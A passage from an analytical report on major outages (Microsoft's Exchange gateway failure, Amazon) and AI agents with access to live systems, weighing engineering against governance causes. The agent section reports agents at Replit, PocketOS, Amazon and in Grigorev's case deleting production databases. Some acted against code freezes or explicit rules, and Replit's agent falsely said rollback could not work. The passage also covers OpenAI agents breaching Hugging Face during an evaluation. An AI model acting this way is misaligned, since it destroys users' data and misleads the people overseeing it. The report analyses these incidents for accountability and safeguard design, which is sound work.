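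Microsoft released the update in stages over several weeks and observed no problems, according to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). A staged rollout would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file within minutes, but this defect appeared only under particular loads. Load tests had a better chance of finding it, but Microsoft had run them on older, less powerful servers, where the problem was less likely to appear.

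Three conditions exposed the defect:

- **Reduced capacity:** nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service.
- **Shifted traffic:** about 15 hours before the outage, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved automatically from another gateway to the one that Exchange used.
- **Peak load:** the failure came at the busiest time of the American working day.

Microsoft described the three conditions, even in combination, as within normal operating limits. American traffic peaks every working day, and Teams could routinely move between gateways. Once the defect was in place, a similar combination would probably have exposed it eventually. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) is an example of press coverage that made the outage sound like exceptional bad luck.

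Microsoft's explanation of the reduced capacity also changed. The preliminary report of 15 November attributed it to an "unrelated issue from the previous day", while the final report five days later attributed it to planned maintenance. Both could be true if something went wrong during the maintenance. The difference matters because if staff had chosen to take the servers out of use for maintenance, they might have been able to bring some back when the Teams traffic arrived.

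### Whether Microsoft already knew of the bug

The preliminary report indicates that Microsoft wrote the July update to correct an earlier problem, and that the update had reached these servers and introduced the new defect. On this account, the failure differs from that of Two Sigma, which left a known fault uncorrected, although the headline text of *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) suggests a similar failure by referring to a "previously-encountered bug".

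Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft made the update only for the gateway servers. The final report likewise states that standard Windows did not contain the defect. Millions of ordinary Windows users therefore had no chance to find and report it first.

According to Microsoft, the update ran worldwide for more than three months "without impact", which suggests that nobody knew about the defect. But isolated servers in some regions began to fail shortly before the outage, after Teams moved. Engineers received a high-priority alert about Exchange at 16:20 UTC, 75 minutes before the general collapse. Moving Teams away again might have relieved the gateway, but the engineers did not yet know what was wrong.

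### From a few servers to 80%

When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's software redirected its traffic to servers that were still working. Redirection is sensible when the fault is limited to one server, but heavy load had caused this failure, and the redirected traffic put more load on servers with the same defect.

Suppose 100 identical servers normally share the traffic equally. With 14 out of service, each of the rest carries about 16% more than usual. With half gone, each remaining server's load doubles. Microsoft eventually lost more than 80%, which would leave each remaining server with over five times its normal share.

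Outside measurements broadly confirm this account. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) used traffic records from many broadband providers to trace the collapse. It began in Santiago and Chicago and spread to most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes. About 20 minutes after it began, Exchange traffic had fallen sharply around the world.

Microsoft divides its network into sections so that a failure in one region stays there. In this outage the barriers failed because of what the preliminary report called "a separate issue". Microsoft also had a second gateway of a different design, a protection that Britain's NATS lacked when its main and backup processors ran the same software. Teams and several other services could switch to the second gateway, but Exchange, the most affected service, could not, which Office Watch attributed to its scale.

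| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | Engineers receive an alert about Exchange |
| 17:35 | Exchange traffic begins to collapse |
| 19:20 | Engineers have established that missing servers, not extra users, are causing the overload |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other repairs have not worked |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin restoring the older code |
| 11:20 | Traffic starts to recover |
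| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 16:10 | The official end of the disruption |

*The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives the official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes. Redmond's organisation was without normal email for nearly 18 hours, about the same as Infoblox's estimate. The official figure is longer because it runs from the first signs of trouble to the recovery of the last services.

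Hospitals, police departments and schools had to work around the outage, which also disrupted government systems in Japan, according to news reports collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026). Administrators also lost access to Intune, which they use to manage their organisations' devices.

### When automatic recovery becomes the hazard

Restarting Microsoft's servers did not help at first, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned. Email programs and phones that cannot connect keep trying. Infoblox measured connection attempts at up to 68% above the expected level, while responses fell to about 73% below it.

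Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the backlog keeps the system down after the original fault is gone. Amazon's leases followed the same pattern, since each failed renewal returned to the queue and added to the load that had made it fail. Engineers had to limit demand before either system could recover.

Microsoft admitted that its automatic recovery was "not designed" for so many unresponsive servers. Its usual tools for reversing a change did not help either, because the faulty update was over three months old. Engineers first had to find out which change was responsible, and they began reversing it 15 hours after the first alert. CrowdStrike, by contrast, could withdraw its file after 78 minutes because the crashes followed the release almost at once.

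Manual repairs carry a similar risk. In July 2026, engineers set off an outage of about five hours in the West US region of Microsoft's Azure cloud while working on a network device to make the cloud more reliable. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) cites the outage as support for a conjecture that reliable systems often fail when people try to repair them. The gateway update, installed the same month, also fits the conjecture.

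Systems of this size need automatic recovery because servers fail constantly and staff could not redirect traffic by hand each time. A better answer than removing it is to limit how much an automatic system may change before a person has to approve more. An outage would then affect only some users.

### The promised repairs

| Repair | Type |
|---|---|
| Amazon: correct the race between Enactors | Code fix |
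| Amazon: keep the Planner and Enactors off worldwide until then | Limit on automation |
| Amazon: add protection against applying incorrect DNS plans | Limit on automation |
| Amazon: cap the capacity that a load balancer can remove after failed health checks | Limit on automation |
| Amazon: slow incoming work when queues grow long | Limit on automation |
| Amazon: test EC2's recovery process for faults introduced by later changes | Procedure |
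| Microsoft: return the gateway code to its earlier state | Code fix |
| Microsoft: deal with major outages within an hour (reported plan) | Procedure |

Most of Amazon's repairs limit its automation, which is appropriate because automatic systems spread the outage. But Amazon did not promise a written recovery procedure for EC2, although it had found that EC2 lacked one. The new tests may reduce the need for one by catching the problem earlier, but they will not help engineers recover from a collapse that the tests missed.

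*Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage* (Giret, 2026), an account of Microsoft's internal response, reports the one-hour goal. The goal is very ambitious, because in November Microsoft's engineers needed three hours from the first alert just to establish that missing servers were causing the overload. To meet it, they would need a way to restore service before they understood the fault, much as Knight's technicians could have disconnected SMARS without finding the old code. The next steps in Microsoft's final report run into 2027, and some have no date, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

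### Engineering failures or governance failures?

Neither outage would have happened without a fault. DynamoDB would have kept its addresses without the race condition, and Microsoft's servers would have coped with the load if the July update had been sound.

It is harder to judge whether Amazon lacked an ordinary control for containing the failure. A hard block on deleting every address for a major service would almost certainly have prevented the outage. Google's engineers had learned a related lesson when an empty list caused a program to erase disks. But there is no evidence that comparable companies used such a block for DNS in 2025, so it may not count as an ordinary control. A recovery procedure was more ordinary, but it would only have shortened the disruption.

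Microsoft's regional barriers count as an ordinary control because Microsoft had already built them. If they had worked, most of the world would probably have kept its email. Under the two-part test, the spread of the outage was therefore a governance failure. But the test is too blunt here because it doesn't distinguish a safeguard that nobody maintained from one that engineers tested carefully and that failed for an obscure reason. Which description fits Microsoft depends on who was responsible for the barriers and how they had tested them.

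Both outages can reasonably be called engineering failures. Staff were watching and responded quickly. Amazon's engineers had the authority to switch off address automation worldwide. Microsoft followed its rules for releasing changes, and its mistake was to run the load tests on unrepresentative machines. Assigning an owner to every component would not have revealed how two Enactors would behave during a rare delay.

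Perrow's theory of normal accidents also fits these outages better than it fits Knight's failure. Knight lacked a simple limit that the law required, while Amazon and Microsoft had several layers of protection that interacted badly. Even so, a cap on how quickly software can remove capacity, like a cap on a trading position, works without anyone having to foresee the particular fault. Whether automation needs such a cap is partly a management decision. So is running an email service with millions of users without a second gateway to switch to, though building one may have been too expensive to justify.

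On this evidence, Amazon's outage was mainly an engineering failure that a missing procedure made longer. Microsoft's may have been the same, but the failed barriers make a governance explanation more plausible than in Amazon's case.

### Companies as their own reviewers

A company has reason to prefer a technical explanation, because a rare bug sounds like bad luck and a missing procedure or untested barrier suggests neglect. Delta's claim of gross negligence against CrowdStrike shows how much that difference can matter in court. A regulator writing an enforcement order from the same facts would probably have called Microsoft's load tests inadequate controls.

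The format of these reviews also encourages technical answers. For major failures, AWS commits to publishing a summary of the scope of the impact, the contributing factors and the actions taken. A summary can meet that standard without recording who accepted a risk, what earlier warnings staff had raised or why nobody had written a procedure. Finding few governance failures in a summary is therefore weak evidence that governance was sound.

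Heer (2026) argued in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World* that a company as large and important as Microsoft cannot be trusted to criticise itself enough. Heer especially doubted that a company selling AI development tools would admit it if such tools had contributed, but thought it too early to speculate that they had. Heer wrote a week before the final report, so the argument is a reason for caution, not a finding about what Microsoft left out.

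Both companies made admissions that deserve considerable trust because they reflect badly on the company making them, including Amazon's about the missing procedure and Microsoft's about its weaker test machines. Outsiders can also check when and where traffic fell, as Infoblox did, but traffic records don't show whether anyone had questioned the barriers before November.

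## AI agents with access to live systems, 2025–2026

An AI agent chooses its own steps, unlike the automated systems in the earlier cases, which followed steps that programmers had fixed in advance. A person gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, and a language model works out which commands to run on real computers. In 2025 and 2026, several agents deleted live databases or other working systems without being asked to. The people and companies involved then disagreed over whether to blame the model or whoever had given it access.

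The evidence comes mainly from the customers affected and the companies themselves. It ranges from a few social media posts to detailed post-mortems.

### Delegating action and delegating discretion

A script written to delete files more than 30 days old does only that. An agent told to free disk space might delete old files, compress photographs or erase a backup. It may choose well, but the person who gave it the goal does not know beforehand which it will do.

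*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes delegating action from delegating discretion. Someone who runs a script delegates only the performance of a task, while someone who uses an agent also delegates the judgement about how to do it. The agent's language model turns the goal into a plan, and a second component carries it out using files, websites and other software. The result can depart from what the user wanted at either stage.

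Poor judgement can also produce a correct answer. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent all of them, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's numerical check.

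Users can find such errors by reading the record of an agent's work, but the records are long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked together on a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

### Replit's code freeze, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, ran a 12-day experiment with it. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system, but the agent deleted his live database.

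Lemkin had also instructed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). After the deletion, the agent wrongly said that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the live database and that this "should never be possible". The agent could delete the data because, although it was meant for building and testing software, it could also change the live database. The freeze and the approval step existed only as instructions to the agent, and apparently nothing in Replit's software enforced them.

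Replit started to separate development databases from live ones that weekend. It also improved its rollback function and began work on a "planning-only" mode to let users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Tom's Hardware took Masad's response to mean that a code freeze would hold in future. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem.

Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes, because it works even if the agent misunderstands or disregards an instruction.

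### Amazon's Kiro agent, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, customers in one of Amazon's two mainland China regions lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending on Amazon's cloud. The interruption was far smaller than Amazon's October 2025 outage, but it attracted attention in 2026 when the Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent.

The newspaper, citing four unnamed people, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One of the four said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

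Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". An employee's access role had the wrong permissions, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. No customer had contacted Amazon about the interruption.

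In its statement, Amazon does not say what Kiro did, so it neither confirms nor denies the deletion. Amazon has not published its internal review of the incident. It makes Kiro, so it also has a commercial reason to clear the agent of blame. The newspaper's sources had inside knowledge, but outsiders cannot check their claims or motives.

Despite Amazon's tone, both accounts say that the access was too broad or too loosely supervised. Amazon's main correction was to require a second person's review for access to production (live) systems, which implies that this review had not been mandatory before. A blog post in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) states that engineers typically needed a colleague's approval to change live systems, but that Kiro's changes did not trigger this requirement. The post is weak evidence because it also describes a second AI-related outage that Amazon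 says never happened.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website suffered several serious outages in a week. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer acted on inaccurate information, not because an AI wrote faulty code.

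### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

A deletion in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, hosted its database with Railway. On 24 April a coding agent deleted the database in nine seconds, as PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

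The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The sequence was short:

1. The agent found that a credential did not match and set out to correct the problem by deleting a storage volume.
2. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses.
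3. The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account. The agent used it to send a single deletion command.
4. Railway's system accepted the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared from view with it.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, though it later recovered everything.

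Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, concedes that the company treated the same command differently depending on how it arrived. When a person deleted a volume through the website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, in case they changed their mind. When a program sent the command directly, Railway erased the volume at once. Like Citigroup's limit on basket trades, the safeguard existed in one part of the business but not in another. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now applied to both routes, and it has also delayed the deletion of backups.

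Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to a single project or environment did exist, but admitted that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose. Both may be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limited where a program could act but did not restrict it to one kind of action. If Crane's token had to manage the web addresses of the live service, a narrower one might still have been able to delete the live database.

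Each account is biased. Crane wrote while his data still seemed lost, had contacted lawyers and said little about his lack of a recent backup elsewhere. Abdelwahab's article is partly an advertisement for Railway's agent and other tools, and the claim that one of them makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" deserves scepticism. But the admissions about the missing delay and the confusing tokens are credible because they count against Railway.

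### A deletion the user could have stopped

Another post-mortem from 2026 is relevant to the common proposal to prevent these incidents by keeping a person watching. In February, the engineer Alexey Grigorev wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had lost the live system behind an online course platform while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was helping him set up a different website.

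Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. He had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. He noticed, stopped the work and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also gave the agent an archive from his old computer so it could compare the two sets.

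The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then wrote that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev saw the message, thought it made sense and let the agent continue. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the backups he could see. Amazon's support staff found another copy and restored it a day later.

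Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake only created the duplicates. The live system was deleted because the agent swapped one file for another and Grigorev did not notice.

Grigorev had the authority to stop the agent, a few moments to do so and a plain statement of what it was about to do, but he did not know that the list of things to destroy had changed. His experience supports Passi and Singh's argument that intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, and that builders tend to supply pause buttons and confirmation prompts without giving users a clear account of what the agent has done. An approval step at Amazon or Replit would have helped only if the person approving had understood what the agent was about to delete.

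### The model or the person who gave it access

Lemkin blamed the tool. He asked how anyone could use it on a live system "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database", The Stack reported. Crane made a similar complaint about Cursor, stressing that he had used what he called the best model on sale and given it explicit safety rules. Their argument has merit, because a human contractor who deleted a database during a freeze would be to blame even if the client had been careless with passwords. And if responsibility always falls on whoever granted the access, AI companies have less reason to build agents that follow instructions.

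Both men quoted the agents' own explanations. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it said it had broken. These explanations are poor evidence because a language model asked to explain itself generates a plausible account, which may not match what led to the action. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was easy to check. One of the rules the PocketOS agent listed was about commands for managing versions of code and, as quoted, did not mention databases.

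Grigorev took the opposite view and wrote, "This incident was my fault". He had let the agent run commands that he should have reviewed. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had also ignored its advice to keep the new website separate from the course platform.

The idea of delegated discretion helps to assess these claims, but it fits Amazon's case better than Replit's. If the newspaper's sources are right, Amazon's engineers gave Kiro a problem and the discretion to choose how to solve it. Amazon is correct that the permissions made the deletion possible, but someone or something also had to choose deletion, so the involvement of an agent was hardly a coincidence.

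Lemkin had tried to remove the agent's discretion by telling it not to change anything and to show him its proposals first. The agent could still change the live database, and Replit controlled that access. The case calls for a distinction between the discretion a user grants in words and the discretion that permissions allow. When the two differ, only the permissions limit what an agent can do by mistake.

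The two-question test for governance failure gives fairly consistent results:

| Case | Would a faultless agent have avoided the harm? | Control that would probably have contained it | Was the control ordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Separate live database | Probably, since other platforms offered it |
| Amazon | Yes, if Kiro made the deletion | Informed review by a second person | Probably, though the evidence for Amazon's earlier practice is weak |
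| PocketOS | Yes | 48-hour delay before deletion | Yes, Railway's website already had it |
| Grigorev | Probably | Deletion protection on the database | Yes, Amazon offered it as a setting |

In each case, a model error probably started the harm and a missing control allowed it. Amazon treats these as alternatives when it says "user error" and "not AI", but both can contribute to the same incident. Blaming the model also leaves open who should be held responsible, since an agent cannot pay compensation or correct its own permissions. In practice, the blame must fall on the company that trained the model, the company that connected it to other software, or the person who used it.

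Passi and Singh fear that users will too often become "moral crumple zones", a borrowed term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others helped cause. Crane could not have added a delay to Railway's deletion command, and Lemkin could not have separated Replit's databases. Grigorev had less of an excuse because he controlled his own settings.

### Does "going rogue" hide the developer's responsibility?

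Lemkin wrote in a post, which LatestLY reproduced, that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze". The phrase "goes rogue" became more common after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects that the phrase treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Singh argues that a company that deploys agents must enforce limits on them even if it cannot foresee what they will try. Singh points out that OpenAI's staff noticed unexpected activity weeks earlier and let the evaluation continue. The people who handled a later problem did not know about the first one. OpenAI has since said that it is clarifying override authority, including who can stop an evaluation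 and who can allow it to resume.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a related argument in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that he called the breach "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the suit alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld details from investigators. These are one side's allegations in a case less than a month old.

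OpenAI responded that it is working on the problem and that the suit targets something faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If every lab has the problem, OpenAI may not have fallen below the industry's usual standard, but a problem known across the industry is also easier to foresee, which could weaken this defence.

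Nobody at OpenAI or Replit wanted these results, so "going rogue" is partly accurate, but the phrase is misleading when it suggests that nobody could have limited them.

### Rules that depend on the model they restrain

When a model at a shop or a trading firm makes an error, it produces a wrong forecast, and other software determines how to use it. An agent acts directly, and its makers intend it to choose among actions that nobody has listed. Deciding which actions it may carry out is a matter of governance, so a bad choice that reaches a live system usually involves both a model error and a governance failure.

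Governance mistakes and model errors are especially hard to separate when the safeguard is a written instruction. Lemkin's freeze and Crane's safety rules were meant as controls, but they worked only if the model followed them. If the model errs, the control can fail for the same reason, much as NATS's backup processor failed because it ran the same software as the main one. Crane himself wrote that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Relying on them to protect a live database is a governance mistake, even though the model's disobedience is also an error.

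Removing all discretion would solve the problem, but it would also remove much of what makes agents useful. Grigorev gave up some of that usefulness. His agent may no longer run Terraform commands or write files, and he reviews every plan himself. Railway instead lets agents act and gives people two days to reverse a deletion. This takes less attention, but it cannot undo a payment or a password leak, and it fails if nobody notices the deletion in time. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes won't necessarily be easier to catch. Passi and Singh argue that people grow complacent about an agent that is nearly always right.

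Some engineers want AI agents to respond first when a system fails and to call a person only if they cannot repair it, which would require permission to change live systems without approval. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) predicts that such agents will handle many incidents well, then misdiagnose one and make it worse before calling anyone. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, possibly while the agents were still making changes. This is a forecast, but Amazon's and Microsoft's outages showed that much simpler recovery software can prolong a failure. The staff on duty would need a quick way to withdraw the agents' access that does not depend on the agents.

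## How far the cases show that governance was the cause

The table compares the thirteen cases, and its last two columns give the answers to the fault and containment questions. "Unclear" means that the public evidence is not enough to decide.

| Case | What started it | Named owner | Authority and means to stop it | Monitoring | Earlier warning | Harm even with faultless model and code? | Would an ordinary control have contained it? |
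|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Software defect | Unclear | No procedure | Staff did not read the emails | Smaller loss in 2011 | No | Almost certainly |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Trader's mistake | Unclear | Yes | Desk did not pass on alerts | Yes, but not about the missing limit | Yes | Yes |
| Two Sigma, 2019–2023 | Deliberate changes to models | Apparently none | Yes, but managers could not agree | None until August 2023 | Yes, in writing | Yes | Very probably |
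| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Model error after a false sensor reading | Yes, but he lacked key facts | Yes, but pilots lacked information | Alert did not work on most aircraft | Yes, in writing | No | Almost certainly |
| NATS, 2023 | Software defect | Nobody led the whole response | System stopped itself | Yes | Duplicate codes were a known problem | No | Probably |
| US ground stop, 2026 | Router installation | Unclear | Yes, the contractor | Unclear | Failed installation in October, according to the FAA | Unclear | Too early to say |
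| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Software defect | Unclear | CrowdStrike yes, customers no | Unclear | None known | No | Almost certainly |
| Amazon cloud, 2025 | Software defect | Unclear | Yes | Yes | None known | No | Uncertain |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Software defect | Unclear | Yes | Yes | None known | No | Probably |
| Replit, 2025 | Probable model error | Unclear | Only written instructions to the agent | Unclear | None known | No | Probably |
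| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Disputed | Unclear | Unclear | Engineers reportedly did not intervene | None known | Probably not | Probably |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Probable model error | Split between customer and host | No time to use it | None in time | Customers' complaints about access, according to the founder | No | Probably |
| Grigorev, 2026 | Probable model error | Yes, the user | Yes | Yes, but he missed a change | Advice to separate his systems | Probably not | Probably |

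Missing governance seldom started these incidents, but it usually let them grow. In 11 of the 13 cases, an ordinary control would probably or certainly have contained the harm. In all but two cases, Citigroup and Two Sigma, the harm depended on a fault in the models or code.

The evidence on ownership is limited. In eight cases the public record does not show whether the system had a named owner, often because the reviewers did not address the question. Boeing had a named owner for its system, but the dangerous design still entered service. Authority to stop the system is better documented, and in most cases somebody had it. The Citigroup trader, the MAX pilots and Grigorev could all intervene, but at first they did not understand what their systems were doing.

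In six cases the organisation already used the missing control, or something close to it, elsewhere, so it could not plausibly say that it had never thought of it. Knight had automatic limits in one trading group, Citigroup had a basket limit in New York, and Boeing compared two sensors on a tanker aircraft. CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, Railway delayed deletions made through its website, and Two Sigma locked its models' code but not their parameters.

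The cases differ most in how long people had to act. Two Sigma's managers had years, so better monitoring could have helped. PocketOS had seconds, so only an automatic safeguard could have helped there.

Eleven out of thirteen is also a suspiciously high score, because the requirement that a control be "ordinary" only partly corrects for hindsight.

### Judging decisions when the outcome is known

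*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) measured how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the result and told each of four other groups that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, so three of those four groups received false information.

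English-speaking students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. Students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher chance in all 24 such comparisons, by about 11 percentage points on average. In another experiment, students who had been told an outcome tried to answer as if they did not know it, but still overestimated what they would have foreseen. A reviewer therefore cannot remove the bias just by deciding to ignore the outcome.

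Later attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and failures in 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* gives an example of the effect among regulators. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas, then returned, called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

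Hindsight is much more likely to distort findings about what people should have noticed, such as Knight's unread emails, than findings about controls that a rule already required, such as Knight's capital limit.

Written warnings are also safer evidence, but hindsight can still distort how we read them. Fischhoff found that knowing an outcome changes which facts seem important. Students who believed the British had beaten the Gurkhas rated the relevance of British officers learning caution after setbacks at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. The House committee's staff had about 600,000 pages of records on the MAX and understandably published the engineer's question about a single sensor. They had little reason to count the other worries that did not lead to accidents, so readers cannot tell how much the question stood out in 2015. Two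 Sigma's warnings are more persuasive because employees repeated them for years and managers accepted that there was a problem to solve.

### Where the search for causes stops

In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines flight to Cali, Colombia, wanted to steer towards the Rozo radio beacon, which their chart labelled R, so a pilot typed R into the flight computer. The computer used that letter for another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. The NATS failure also involved a code, DVL, that stood for two places.

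Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* lists seven explanations for the pilot's mistake. They include the crew's failure to check the entry, the computer's poor feedback, the airline's training, the chart supplier's failure to warn airlines of the mismatch and the lack of an international standard. Each accounts for the sequence of events, and Leveson argues that choosing only one may reveal more about the investigator than about the accident. An investigator can always look for an earlier cause, so where to stop is a practical decision. Investigators who aim to assign blame tend to stop when they reach someone suitable to blame.

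This applies to governance findings as well as to "pilot error". The SEC can punish a broker, and its account of Knight ended with the broker's missing procedures. Tracing the causes further back might have led to the SEC itself, which approved the exchange's new scheme only 29 days before the launch. It is fair to ask whether that gave brokers enough time to change their software safely, but SEC enforcement staff were unlikely to pursue the question.

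Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The complexity of failure*, show that an investigator can stop at an immediate cause or trace the causes much further back. At Taipei airport, a crew tried to take off from a closed runway, partly because the lights and signs were deficient, including an important taxiway light that had burnt out. International airport standards did not bind Taiwan because it was outside the United Nations, owing to a long dispute with China that goes back to the Chinese civil war.

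Dekker and colleagues object to the habit of looking for one broken part, whether a machine or a person. They cite an analysis of US aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006 in which investigators attributed 96% largely to the flight crew and 81% to people alone. A review that blames governance instead of a machine or a person can make a similar mistake if it treats "nobody owned the system" as the one broken part. That finding explains little unless the reviewer also finds out why nobody owned it.

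The physician Richard Cook goes further in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calling attribution to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" because an accident needs several faults and none is sufficient alone. He argues that complex systems always contain flaws and that reviewers nearly always discover earlier near-accidents when they look. Software engineers took up the argument early. A 2009 post of the same title on Kitchen Soap, the blog where Allspaw later criticised the Knight order, recommended Cook's paper as required reading for people who run large websites.

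Cook's point rules out missing governance as the sole cause of an accident, but not as a contributing factor. Some contributing factors can still matter more than others. Knight's technician could have prevented one accident by updating the eighth server, but a working position limit would have contained that accident and many others, including ones nobody had imagined. A missing control of this kind therefore deserves more attention than the fault that exposed it, even though both were necessary for the loss.

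### Would good management have made a difference?

Perrow's theory of normal accidents suggests that better governance would not prevent accidents in some systems. He wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2011 that some dangerous systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort".

But Perrow counts a failure as a system accident only if nobody did anything seriously wrong. He excludes the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which he considers avoidable, and he says that preventable accidents are far more common. By this standard, the failures at Knight, Citigroup, Two Sigma and Boeing were not system accidents, and Amazon's cloud outage comes closest to being one.

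Amazon's outage also supports Perrow's warning that backups can add new dangers. It began when two copies of a program, kept in case one failed, interfered with each other. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an older example. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in a Michigan nuclear reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

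Dulac and colleagues nevertheless find Perrow too pessimistic, because he considers no engineering remedy except backups. Designers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or limit damage without predicting what will cause it. Ships, for example, carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every way a ship might sink.

Air traffic control is their main example of deliberate separation. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. This may help explain why the British and American failures stranded passengers without causing a crash. The American data network lacked such separation, since trouble traced to two sites disrupted 17 of 22 control centres. Managers decide how much separation to pay for, so under Perrow's argument the governance question often remains but arises earlier, at the design stage.

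Perrow also explains why organisations fail to prevent avoidable accidents. They are under pressure to produce, investigators have interests of their own, and other people bear much of the cost. NATS fits the last explanation well, because it expected a penalty of only about 2% of the total cost of its failure.

### The missing count of harmless systems

All thirteen cases are in this report because something went wrong. Perrow points out that investigators blame the conditions they find at a plant that had an accident, but nobody studies the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

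Suppose 1,000 firms run similar systems, and 700 of them have no named owner for their system. Ten firms have accidents, and having an owner makes no difference to the risk. About seven of the accidents will happen at firms without an owner, and reviewers may well blame the missing owner even though it had no effect.

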